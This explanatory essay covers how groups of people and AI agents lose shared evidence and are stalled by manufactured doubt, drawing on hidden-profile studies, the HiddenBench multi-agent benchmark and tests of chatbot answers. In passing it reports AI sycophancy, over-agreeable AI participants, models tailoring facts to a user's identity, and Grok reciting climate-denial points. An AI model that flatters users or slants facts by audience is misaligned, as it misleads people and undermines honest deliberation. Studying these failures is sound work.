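# Epistemic fragmentation and weaponised doubt in deliberation among people and AI systems

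## What deliberation needs, and two ways it is damaged

Deliberation is reasoning together towards a judgement or decision by exchanging evidence and arguments that can change minds. Juries, parliamentary committees, hospital ethics boards and families choosing a school all deliberate. Voting alone is not deliberation, because it counts opinions as they stand. The tradition of deliberative democracy, which grew out of the work of Jürgen Habermas, James Fishkin and John Dryzek, holds that the legitimacy of a collective decision depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it.

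Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, sets out what this tradition demands. Participants need the information that bears on the question, a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard, and a willingness to revise their views when they meet better arguments. They should also aim at the common good and be able to trace how their discussion shaped the outcome. The conditions that matter most for getting the answer right are access to the relevant evidence, the chance to challenge it, and willingness to revise. For example, a group whose members can't challenge the evidence will keep an error that one of them could have caught.

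AI systems are now used in deliberation in several ways. People who reason with one another use AI tools to find, summarise or translate material. One person may reason with an AI system about a diagnosis or a vote. AI systems also reason with one another, for example in multi-agent debate, where several systems answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. These uses can strengthen or weaken the conditions for deliberation. Weinberg expects plain-language summaries to narrow the gap between experts and lay participants, but warns that background material tailored to each person could give participants in the same discussion different sets of facts.

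Two of the many ways deliberation can fail concern evidence. Epistemic fragmentation occurs when participants no longer have evidence in common, and weaponised doubt occurs when someone uses uncertainty to stop the group from concluding anything.

### Shared evidence and common ground

*An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Alice and Bob sit together while a dark cloud approaches, and each concludes that rain is coming. The cloud is shared evidence, meaning evidence that all participants can examine. If each merely knew privately that rain was coming, that would be shared knowledge. Common knowledge also requires that Alice knows that Bob knows, that Bob knows that Alice knows that he knows, and so on without end.

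The difference affects what people do. Suppose Alice and Bob are organising a street party, and it takes both of them to carry the tables indoors. If each sees the cloud from their own kitchen, each may stay inside, because neither can count on the other to come out.

No finite mind can run through an endless chain. Ye and colleagues therefore follow the psychologist Herbert Clark, who built on the philosopher David Lewis, in relying on something smaller. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is a state of affairs *s* such that:

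- everyone has information that *s* holds;
- *s* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
- *s* indicates to everyone that *p*.

Here *s* is the cloud that two people sitting side by side can both plainly see, and *p* is the coming rain. Each person can infer a few steps of the chain from *s*, which is enough for them to start carrying tables.

Conversation also creates common ground. One person presents an idea and the other accepts it, sometimes just by carrying on. In another example from Ye and colleagues, Bob refers to a picture on a wall as street art. Alice could have called it graffiti, but she says yes and regrets that the owner will paint over it, and from then on they both treat it as street art.

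Acceptance of this kind is weaker than belief. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) define it as treating a proposition as true for the purpose of a conversation or an argument, whether or not one believes it. Common ground is what all participants accept, and know the others accept, for the purposes of the discussion. A defence lawyer can accept the prosecution's timeline temporarily to show that it does not support the charge. An AI system can likewise share common ground with a person even if no one has settled whether it has beliefs. Common ground can be false, so participants also need shared evidence that they can go back to when reconsidering a point they accepted too quickly.

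### Weighing the evidence

A credence is how probable someone takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The two combine in a simple rule, which works on odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Say Alice begins with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, or odds of 1 to 1. She then sees a cloud of a kind that, in her experience, precedes 60% of wet afternoons and 20% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her new odds are 3 to 1, and her credence is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

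Bob, who began at 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4), moves to odds of 3 to 4, a credence of about 0.43. The two saw the same cloud and agreed on how strong a sign it was. They still differ, though neither made a mistake and both moved in the same direction. A second, independent sign of equal strength would bring them to 0.9 and 0.69.

Evidence that is equally probable whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, produces evidence of this kind. If an assistant would endorse Alice's forecast whether or not it was right, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 0.75. If she mistakes the endorsement for independent evidence with a ratio of 3, she moves to 0.9 without having learned anything.

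Groups also rely on how confident their members sound, because nobody can check everything personally. That works only if the members have good calibration, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If Alice is well calibrated, it should rain on about three in four of the afternoons for which she gives rain a credence of 0.75. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day for a party.

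### Epistemic fragmentation

Epistemic fragmentation is a state in which participants have or trust such different evidence that they cannot check or correct one another. Suppose Alice and Bob are in separate houses, each with a weather app that the other distrusts. Her app shows rain and his shows sun. Both start with a 0.5 probability of rain. Her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 for rain and his has a ratio of 1/3, so they end at 0.75 and 0.25. Each has reasoned correctly, but they cannot find out which app is wrong by talking to each other. Two AI systems that search separate document collections, with no access to each other's, are in the same position. Plain disagreement is milder, because people who read the same radar image differently can still check each other's readings against it.

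Authors use the term "epistemic fragmentation" in more than one way. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, mean that consumers cannot see what others see. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends this sense to people profiled by automated systems, for example in healthcare or insurance. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, a survey of experts on AI disinformation, use the term for both the erosion of a shared factual basis and people no longer believing that truth can be found.

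Fragmentation and weaponised doubt have different effects and need different remedies. Someone who sees only a private selection of evidence may be entirely confident, while someone who has given up on truth is confident of nothing. Showing Bob what Alice sees could help if he lacked her evidence, but it would do little if he took every forecast for a fake.

Fragmentation can also arise without any deception, as Ye and colleagues found in computer simulations. In their model, simulated people in a network exchange competing items, such as rival slang words. At each step, one of them sends an item to a neighbour, who accepts or rejects it. If the reply gets lost, the sender treats the silence as acceptance, rejection or something in between. Each simulated person keeps a score from −1 to +1 for how certain they are that others know each item.

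The population tended to split into clusters with separate common grounds as the number of competing items grew, especially when senders usually saw the reply. A single common ground spread through the whole population when replies often went missing and senders took silence for rejection. Common ground collapsed altogether when senders took silence for acceptance and had many items to choose from.

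Ye and colleagues suggest that online exchange is particularly likely to fragment common ground, because replies are rarer online and silence is ambiguous. That inference depends on how people online interpret silence, since lost replies can also unite a population in the model. The items in the model are neither true nor false, so the result concerns agreement and not accuracy.

### Weaponised doubt

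Weaponised doubt is doubt that someone spreads to prevent or delay a conclusion, regardless of what the evidence supports. The tobacco industry's long campaign against findings on smoking is the best-known case. The street party example shows how such doubt differs from more legitimate kinds of doubt.

Suppose the neighbours agree to move indoors if their credence in rain reaches 0.7. The cloud has raised it to 0.75, so they should start carrying. One neighbour objects that the cloud may pass to the north. She proposes checking the rain radar and promises to carry in the first table if it shows the cloud heading their way. Her doubt is honest because she can say what evidence would settle the matter.

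Carl, who sells ice cream and does better outdoors, could try ordinary persuasion by showing a favourable forecast and arguing that the afternoon will stay dry. He wants the others to accept a particular belief, and even if his forecast is bogus, he has made a claim that they can refute by checking the radar.

Or Carl could make no forecast at all. He remarks that clouds often blow over, that the apps contradict one another, and that it would be sensible to wait another hour. When someone shows him the radar image, he asks how old it is. He doesn't need to convince anybody that it will stay dry. If his remarks lower the likelihood ratio the neighbours give the cloud from 3 to 2, their credence falls from 0.75 to 0.67. They still think rain is more likely than not, but their credence is now below their threshold, so the tables stay outside.

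The definition depends on the doubter's purpose, which other people can rarely observe. An honest doubter might also ask how old the radar image is. The doubter's conduct over time is a better guide, particularly whether he says in advance what would settle the question and accepts it when it arrives. But a sincere person may fail this test because he has only a vague unease, which may turn out to be right. A strategist can name a standard that no evidence could meet, and people who repeat a planted doubt often believe it. Calling a critic's doubt weaponised is also an easy way to avoid answering it. Asking what would settle the matter is therefore a sensible first reply to any doubt, and it puts little burden on an honest doubter.

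### From persuasion to disruption

Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in their review *Misinformation as strategy* that Carl's second tactic has grown more prominent in public life. Misinformation affects memory, beliefs, reasoning and decisions, and people have long spread it deliberately to persuade others. According to the review, people with something to gain increasingly use it to create uncertainty about what anyone can know, building "alternative realities" that undermine shared truth and trust in institutions.

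Social media helps them, because algorithms amplify the material, influencers pass it on and audiences add to it. Generative AI makes misleading content faster to produce and easier to personalise, but also provides tools for detecting it. If the damage reaches the standards people use to judge claims, correcting false claims one at a time will leave much of it in place. Ecker and colleagues therefore call for a combination of psychological, technological, educational and regulatory measures.

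Lewandowsky's essay *Willful Construction of Ignorance* illustrates the contrast by comparing the claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction with Donald Trump's false statements. The weapons campaign was deceptive, but the dispute was about a single reality, in which Iraq either had the weapons or did not. In Lewandowsky's view, Trump's claims often reject the idea that some things are true regardless of anyone's opinion. Lewandowsky and Garcia, in *The Role of Epistemic Drift in Online Civic Discourse about Science*, suggest that what people mean by honesty has changed more broadly, moving away from evidence and towards belief, feeling and intuition.

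It is unclear how far misinformation has shifted from persuasion to disruption. The preprint of the 2026 review, *Misinformation—From Persuasion to Strategic Manipulation*, states outright that the function of misinformation has shifted, while the published abstract says only that a strategic use has become more prominent. The abstract's claim is easier to defend because a single campaign can serve both aims. For example, a false story about a rigged election persuades people that a particular candidate won and also damages their trust in the counting of votes. To show that disruption had replaced persuasion, researchers would have to classify many years of campaigns by intention.

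### How each harm feeds the other

A divided group cannot jointly answer a doubt. When Carl questions the radar, Alice can reply for everyone if the neighbours all watch the same screen and have found it reliable before. If each relies on an app that the others distrust, Bob has no reason to accept her reply. *Filter Babel* (2026) argues similarly that a public can identify and contest disinformation only while its members share enough reference points to hold one another accountable. The paper is concerned with people who encounter the same real events through largely fictional frames of reference made for each of them individually.

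Doubt about a common source, in turn, divides a group further. Suppose Alice and Bob both relied on the national weather service until Carl convinced them that it was worthless. They now give its forecasts a likelihood ratio of 1, so both return to a probability of 0.5. They still need a forecast for their party, so each turns to one of the two apps from before, and their probabilities move to 0.75 and 0.25, even though Carl argued for neither position.

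Hameleers and van der Meer (2025), in *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism*, describe a political counterpart, in which misinformation and accusations against the established media, science and the courts strain common authorities, while partisan bias increasingly influences claims about truth. Trust may be slow to repair because, as *Filter Babel* notes, it depends on familiarity and shared experience. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme endpoint, atomisation, in which countless fairly isolated pairs of one person and one AI system, or small groups with several AI agents, each have their own standards of evidence. This is a conjecture, which the paper presents as one of three possible trajectories.

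In *Misinformation is a symptom*, a reply to Ecker and colleagues (2025), Altay and Mercier (2026) argue that polarisation and widespread mistrust come first and make misinformation appealing. They grant that misinformation shapes the form a false belief takes, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but say this does not show that it causes people to refuse vaccines. If they are right, silencing Carl would achieve little, because Bob already distrusted his neighbours and would have found another reason to ignore the radar. Their account fits the claim that division makes groups receptive to doubt, but it challenges the claim that doubt creates division. The test is whether people who trust a common source, and one another, become divided after someone casts doubt on that source.

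## How a group goes wrong when its evidence is divided

A group can have all the evidence it needs and still choose wrongly, because no single member has enough of it. Psychologists study this with a group task called the hidden profile, in which the facts known to every member favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling what they know. The facts are true and the members are honest, so the group can choose wrongly without anyone deceiving it.

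### A worked case

Alice, Bob and Dana have to pick an indoor venue for their street party. All three know that the church hall is close and cheap. Each also knows one advantage of the school gym that the others don't. Suppose all five advantages matter equally.

| Advantage | Alice | Bob | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall is close | knows | knows | knows |
| The hall is cheap | knows | knows | knows |
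| The gym has a kitchen | knows | | |
| The gym has a ramp | | knows | |
| The gym stays open late | | | knows |
| Member's own count, hall to gym | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

A vote before any discussion would go to the hall unanimously, although the pooled facts favour the gym by three to two.

The rule for updating odds shows how misleading that unanimity is. Suppose each advantage has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its venue being the better one, and everyone starts at odds of 1 to 1. Alice's three facts bring her to 2 × 2 × ½, or odds of 2 to 1 for the hall, a credence of 0.67. All five facts would bring her to odds of 1 to 2, a credence of 0.33. But if she hears only that Bob and Dana also prefer the hall, and treats their verdicts as independent evidence, she arrives at 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a credence of 0.89, because she has counted the two facts they all share three times.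 *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a jury in the same position, with two incriminating facts that every juror knows and three exonerating facts that are each known to only one juror. Combining the jurors' votes as if they were independent produces a guilty verdict.

Partial sharing may not be enough either. If only Bob speaks up, Alice and Dana each count two against two. If Bob and Dana both speak but Alice doesn't mention the kitchen, only she sees the gym ahead, while the other two see a tie.

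Divided evidence is harmless when each person's share supports the same option as the evidence as a whole. It causes trouble when everyone knows the case for the worse option but each person knows only part of the case for the better one. Even then, Alice, Bob and Dana are better placed than neighbours who distrust one another's weather apps, because they could pool everything they know in a minute.

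### The founding experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether groups pool information that only some members have. They asked psychology students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president, first individually and then in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad points, and the rest of each profile was neutral.

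Some groups received the complete profiles. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one bad one. Together, the four members still had every fact. The students knew their descriptions might differ, but they handed them in before the discussion and had to talk from memory.

With complete profiles, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, but with divided profiles only 18% of 38 groups did. Discussion also tended to strengthen the mistake. Among students whose descriptions all favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. After the discussion they remembered more of the winner's good points, though most had already read those points, but no more of the bad points that their colleagues could have told them about.

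Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so in some of the divided groups they gave two members descriptions favouring B and two members descriptions favouring C. These groups did no better than the other divided groups. Across all conditions, 56 groups reached a decision, and in 52 of them the winner had started with at least as many supporters as any rival. The seven divided groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who preferred him from the start.

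One weakness is that "best" here meant rated best by other students, and a third of the students who read everything preferred B or C. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed this ambiguity in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by assigning each characteristic a value and paying participants for choosing the optimal candidate. Groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing, so conflicting tastes or interests can't be the whole explanation.

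The effect has held up well across studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information.

### Why talking often fails to help

The simplest cause, which Stasser and Titus point out, is that the more people know a fact, the more likely it is that at least one of them will remember and mention it. Suppose each neighbour has a probability of 0.5 of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. The hall's closeness, which all three know about, comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, but the ramp, which only one knows about, comes up with a probability of 0.5. All three of the gym's advantages come up only one time in eight.

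People also repeat shared facts more often once they have come up, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to a failure to allow for this repetition. But repeating shared facts may matter less than leaving out unshared ones. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Similarly, *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the meta-analysis, decision quality correlated more strongly with how much of the unique information a group pooled (0.56) than with how far the discussion concentrated on it (0.25). A group can apparently talk at length about the church hall and still decide well, provided that someone also mentions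 the kitchen, the ramp and the closing time.

Early preferences make that less likely. People tend to recall and offer facts that support the option they already favour, and they also judge new facts by that preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion that included every fact. The participants hardly ever found the best candidate, even though they had all the facts and nobody had pressed them to agree.

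Knowing other members' preferences makes the problem worse. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the other members' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they exchanged preferences first. So Alice, Bob and Dana should describe the venues before anyone names a favourite.

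Groups may also stop discussing too soon because they take agreement as a sign that the work is done. When all three neighbours say they prefer the hall, nobody has an obvious reason to ask what else the others know. An over-agreeable AI participant would add to this false reassurance. Genuine dissent can counter it. Nicholson and colleagues list minority dissent among the measures that have improved both the exchange of information and the final decision, along with making members rank all the options and telling them who knows what. Artificial dissent has had less consistent results. In one study, assigning each member a candidate to argue for brought out more unshared facts but did not improve the decision. In another, a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction.

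### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) examines whether groups of AI systems make the same mistake. The paper introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tests 15 language models on it from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Each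 of these four facts looks unremarkable on its own, and the river level is even mildly reassuring to an agent who doesn't know about the dam. Together, they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from earlier human studies. GPT-4.1 generated another 200 candidates, of which 57 passed a filter. A task passed if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own share.

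Each model was then tested in two conditions. In the Hidden Profile condition, each agent received the shared facts plus its own, but was not told that the agents' information differed. The agents voted, discussed and voted again. In the Full Profile condition, each agent received all the facts at the start and voted alone. Accuracy is the proportion of agents that chose the correct option.

| Participants and tasks | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
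|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models, 65 tasks | 0.082 to 0.217 | 0.301 on average | 0.807 on average |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 65 tasks | 0.217 | 0.671 | 0.981 |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |
| People, the same three tasks | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |

Discussion helped most models, but rarely enough. Gemini-2.5-Pro gained the most, 0.454, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing. The 96 human participants, who chatted online in groups of four for 15 minutes, closed a little over half of the gap between their first vote and the full-information score. GPT-4.1 closed less than a third of its gap.

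Neither a model's size nor its general reasoning strength reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do. GPT-5 variants scored well when given all the facts but did not substantially outperform the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini in discussion. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those compared, so the individual scores are dated, but the same gap appeared in a newer model in tests published in August 2026. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents scored 0.431 after an ordinary discussion and 0.954 with full information.

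The comparison isolates the effect of dividing the evidence because the same model faces the same task in both conditions. A low score after discussion therefore cannot simply mean that the problem was too hard. Li and colleagues also asked whether the agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they forced every agent to disclose all its information in the first round. GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.037 to 0.926 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 0.173 to 0.982. Adding an agent that summarised what the others had already disclosed raised GPT-4.1's score only to 0.241.

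This suggests that the AI agents could use the evidence once it was available to them, unlike the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, who usually failed even after reading every fact. The comparison favours GPT-4.1, because the filter had kept only generated tasks that GPT-4.1 could solve with full information, but Gemini-2.5-Flash did even better without that advantage.

On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 0.233 to 0.367, and telling them to share everything raised it to 0.467. Longer discussion did not reliably help, since accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 0.133 at 20. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy more than either instruction did, to 0.492, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 0.889 to 0.306, which suggests that a group already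 exchanging facts well does not need a contrarian.

Larger groups tended to do worse. Discussion added 0.348 to accuracy in groups of three and only 0.006 in groups of seven. The sampling arithmetic predicts such a decline. If seven agents each hold one vital fact and mention it half the time, all seven facts come up in fewer than one discussion in a hundred. But the decline was uneven, and Li and colleagues had only five to seven tasks for each group size other than four.

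Artificial tasks cannot show how often real groups are misled in this way. The designers wrote the tasks so that the shared facts would mislead, and the filter discarded most of the tasks where they didn't. In an actual committee, members' separate information may well support the same conclusion. Real evidence also includes errors and irrelevant detail, and a hospital ethics board usually has no answer key. Stasser and Titus similarly cautioned that a candidate in their study was best only relative to the information the group held.

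### Steering the discussion

If agents can use facts but don't volunteer them, someone could manage the conversation. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller that does this without answering the question itself. After every message, each agent reports how probable it considers each option. The controller combines these reports with estimates of how much new evidence the last message contained and how much it repeated. It then chooses one of four moves:

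- **challenge**: ask for evidence that could support or undermine the leading option;
- **clarify**: ask a dissenting agent to explain its view;
- **seek evidence**: ask for one new fact that bears on the decision;
- **route**: ask an agent that has said little for concise evidence.

The controller directs the first two moves at the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other two at the agent that has spoken least. In the venue example, it would detect that all three neighbours favoured the hall and the conversation was producing nothing new, and would ask Dana for a fact nobody had mentioned.

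Discussion ends when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, when it meets a fixed stopping condition, or when a controller calls a vote. The simplest controller follows fixed rules. It allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if there is a strong leading option, low disagreement and no sign of premature consensus. The system flags premature consensus if, early on, the group's average credence in an option exceeds 0.70 even though the latest message added little new evidence. When discussion ends, the agents vote, and their stated confidence breaks any tie.

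Across 12 models on HiddenBench, this rule-based version reached an average accuracy of 0.83, measured by group decisions rather than individual votes. Agents that took turns reached 0.26, and agents that had all the facts but no discussion reached about 0.70. The controller therefore more than recovered the accuracy lost by dividing the evidence. Much of the additional gain came from small models that performed poorly when given a long list of facts. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 0.369 when it received everything at once and 0.733 in a steered discussion. A fairer comparison would also steer a discussion among agents that have all the facts.

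The gain was smaller on a second set of tasks about planning group travel, where the best version scored 0.67 and turn-taking 0.50. Drawing out the quiet members seems to have mattered more than arguing with the confident ones. When Babu and colleagues removed one move at a time on HiddenBench, accuracy fell most without "route", by 4.6 percentage points on average, followed by "seek evidence" at 3.8. Removing "challenge" lowered it by only 1.2 points.

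Consilience also comes with a statistical guarantee, which is narrower than it may sound. The system gives each state of the discussion a penalty score, *J*, which rises with uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and length and falls with new evidence. The regret of a move is the difference between the *J* it leads to and the lowest *J* that any available move would have led to:

regret of a move = *J* after that move − lowest *J* after any available move

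Babu and colleagues record the controller's regret at a given round in *n* earlier discussions and set a threshold at the *k*-th smallest value, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 19 earlier discussions and α = 0.1, *k* is 18. If the new discussion is statistically like the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's proposal at that round has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold. If it exceeds the threshold, the system substitutes the move with the lowest regret. The method does not guarantee a correct answer, because a low *J* is only a sign of a healthy discussion. The probability guarantee applies to each round separately, not to the whole discussion.

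Calculating regret also takes many model calls, because the system has to try every available move in a copy of the discussion. With four agents and four moves, each message added to the real discussion takes at least 20 calls, for four trial messages and sixteen updated reports of belief, compared with one call when agents take turns. Yet the check seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy, since the rule-based version averaged 0.82 on the same 12 models without it.

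Stopping early saves money but can lower the success rate. In a test with Qwen3-8B, in which the system picked at random among acceptable moves, two versions that averaged between nine and ten rounds both succeeded 82.75% of the time. Two others that stopped after an average of 3.24 and 5.43 rounds succeeded 64.5% and 63% of the time, respectively. The versions also differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of stopping early.

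A much less demanding procedure may recover most of the benefit. Li and colleagues had agents spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts each and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.037 to 0.800 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 0.173 to 0.727.

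The two repairs were tested on somewhat different problems. Li and colleagues left their agents unaware that anyone's information differed, which is much of what makes a hidden profile hard. Babu and colleagues' prompts list each agent's private facts under a heading that marks them as visible only to that agent. An agent can decide what to say much more easily when it knows which of its facts are new to the others, so some of the improvement may come from that label and not from the controller.

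## How AI systems change who sees and trusts which evidence

Participants in a hidden-profile experiment can compare what they know because they are in the same conversation. People usually consult AI systems alone, and may never learn that a neighbour got a different answer. They may also rely on rival AI systems, or dismiss evidence because of who supplied it. Each of these three behaviours can fragment a group's evidence, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

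### What each person is shown

Milano and colleagues developed the argument about exposure for online advertising. Readers of a printed newspaper know that everyone who buys it sees the same advertisements. Two people who open its website may see different ones, and neither can tell what the other saw. Targeting keeps other people from seeing a person's "personal context", which is Milano and colleagues' term for the facts about that person together with the content that person is shown.

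Targeted advertising is a problem for regulators because they have long relied on complaints, and the people who complain are rarely the people at risk. A financial adviser might report an advertisement for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion advertisement that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. If those advertisements were shown only to people short of money or only to teenagers, the adviser and the teacher would never see them. People who do see a harmful advertisement may not recognise the harm, or may even like the advertisement. A sexist car advertisement shown only to people who share the stereotype will draw few complaints. Omissions are even harder to spot, because people don't notice when a job advertisement isn't shown to them.

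Milano and colleagues argue that explaining to people why they see an advertisement is not enough, because they still don't know what others see. They also argue that monitoring by platforms or regulators is inadequate because it is expensive, requires sensitive data about audiences, and leaves a few institutions to decide what counts as harmful. They instead propose a "civic model", in which people can see parts of one another's contexts. One example is the Citizen Browser Project, in which the news organisation The Markup set out to pay a representative sample of internet users to install a browser that would record what platforms showed them. Facebook moved to shut the project down, citing privacy.

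This problem differs from a filter bubble, in which someone sees too narrow a range of views. Alice could read widely and still not know what Bob is reading, so adding variety to her feed would not help her check his.

Milano and colleagues think the argument extends to any online service that personalises what people see. It applies well to chatbot conversations, because the system writes each answer for one person and usually nobody else reads it. But the argument shows only that differences between answers would be hard to notice. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems actually give different people different facts.

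### Testing for different answers

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested two open models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts such as those about climate change, and the correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

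For the yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". They called a model sensitive to an identity on a question if this probability differed significantly between groups. In some applications, both models were sensitive to whether the user was Black or White, or female or male, on more than half of the questions. On political facts, the models leaned towards conservative answers for older users and liberal answers for younger ones.

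These shifts are less alarming in size than in number. Each question was tested across thousands of conversations, so even a very small difference can pass a significance test, and about 5% of questions would pass by chance. For gender and ethnicity, the average shift across an application was roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a probability of "yes" from 0.5 to about 0.525 at most. Many users would see the same answer either way. The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, so some of the effect may come from what people had talked about. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues chose the ones each model was least certain about, where any influence would show most.

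AI systems can also give people different selections of true facts. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark that compares models' answers to users from different demographic groups, found that Qwen-3-Max opened its answers about border control with facts about enforcement for one group of users and with geography for another. The enforcement group had an average age of 39 and was 51% female, while the geography group had an average age of 21 and was 64% female. Not every difference is a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adjusted its explanations to younger users as a teacher would, for instance by comparing border documents to a library card.

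Telling a model who is asking can also change its answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmless medical questions to five open-weight models, with no introduction or with a sentence presenting the user as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Each of the three identities lengthened the answers by about 45%. In a separate set of safety questions, users who claimed expertise received no fewer warnings. Length is a poor measure of quality, which the raters did not score here, and any extra sentence might have had a similar effect. Sadi and colleagues also cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026), who found that models perform worse for users who seem less educated or less fluent in English. Such a difference in quality could do more damage, because the people who get the poorer answers are also less likely to catch the errors.

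These tests show that AI systems answer differently depending on who is asking, but not that they have already given the public incompatible sets of facts. Incomplete information can still cause problems. If Alice hears mostly about border patrols and Bob mostly about terrain, they are much like members of a hidden-profile group. They could fill the gaps by showing each other their answers, but only if they realise the answers differ. An assistant that gives way when users push back would widen the gap further, a weakness discussed in a later section.

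### Rival AI sources

Two people can also receive different facts because they use different AI systems, one of which has been steered by its owner towards a political outlook. A prominent example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok 3 whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok cited findings from the American agencies NASA and NOAA, then set them against the claims of people who play down the risk. Grok told a reporter that the urgency depended on perspective, geography and timeframe, while ChatGPT and Gemini said that climate change was an urgent threat. The next section discusses a climate paper credited to Grok 3.

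Dessler, who had tested AI models for years, said earlier versions of Grok had not answered this way. Théo Alves Da Costa, an engineer who heads the non-profit Data for Good, said Grok produced misleading climate claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did so.

It is less clear why Grok's answers changed. According to Grok's reply to the reporter, xAI had tried to make it politically neutral, but a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, and xAI did not comment. Grok also draws on posts from the social network X, where climate denial is common, so those posts may have contributed to the change.

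Half a year later another climate scientist, Zeke Hausfather, was more reassuring in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* (2025). He found that even Grok was "surprisingly consistent" in giving accurate answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, often to X users who had hoped for a different answer. He attributes this to how companies build language models. Training on vast amounts of text makes common, consistent answers more probable. Further training then narrows the many possible replies to one that people tend to prefer, and many systems also retrieve current sources before answering. A vaccine sceptic can pick an agreeable page from a list of search results, whereas a chatbot normally gives a single answer close to the mainstream.

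The two accounts are compatible, because a model that misleads one time in ten is still accurate the other nine, and Hausfather was describing a later period. The questions also matter, because a question about an "urgent threat" invites a judgement about risk as well as a statement of fact, which leaves more room for slant than a question about what is warming the planet. Neither account is a controlled comparison, and xAI has since replaced the model versions they describe.

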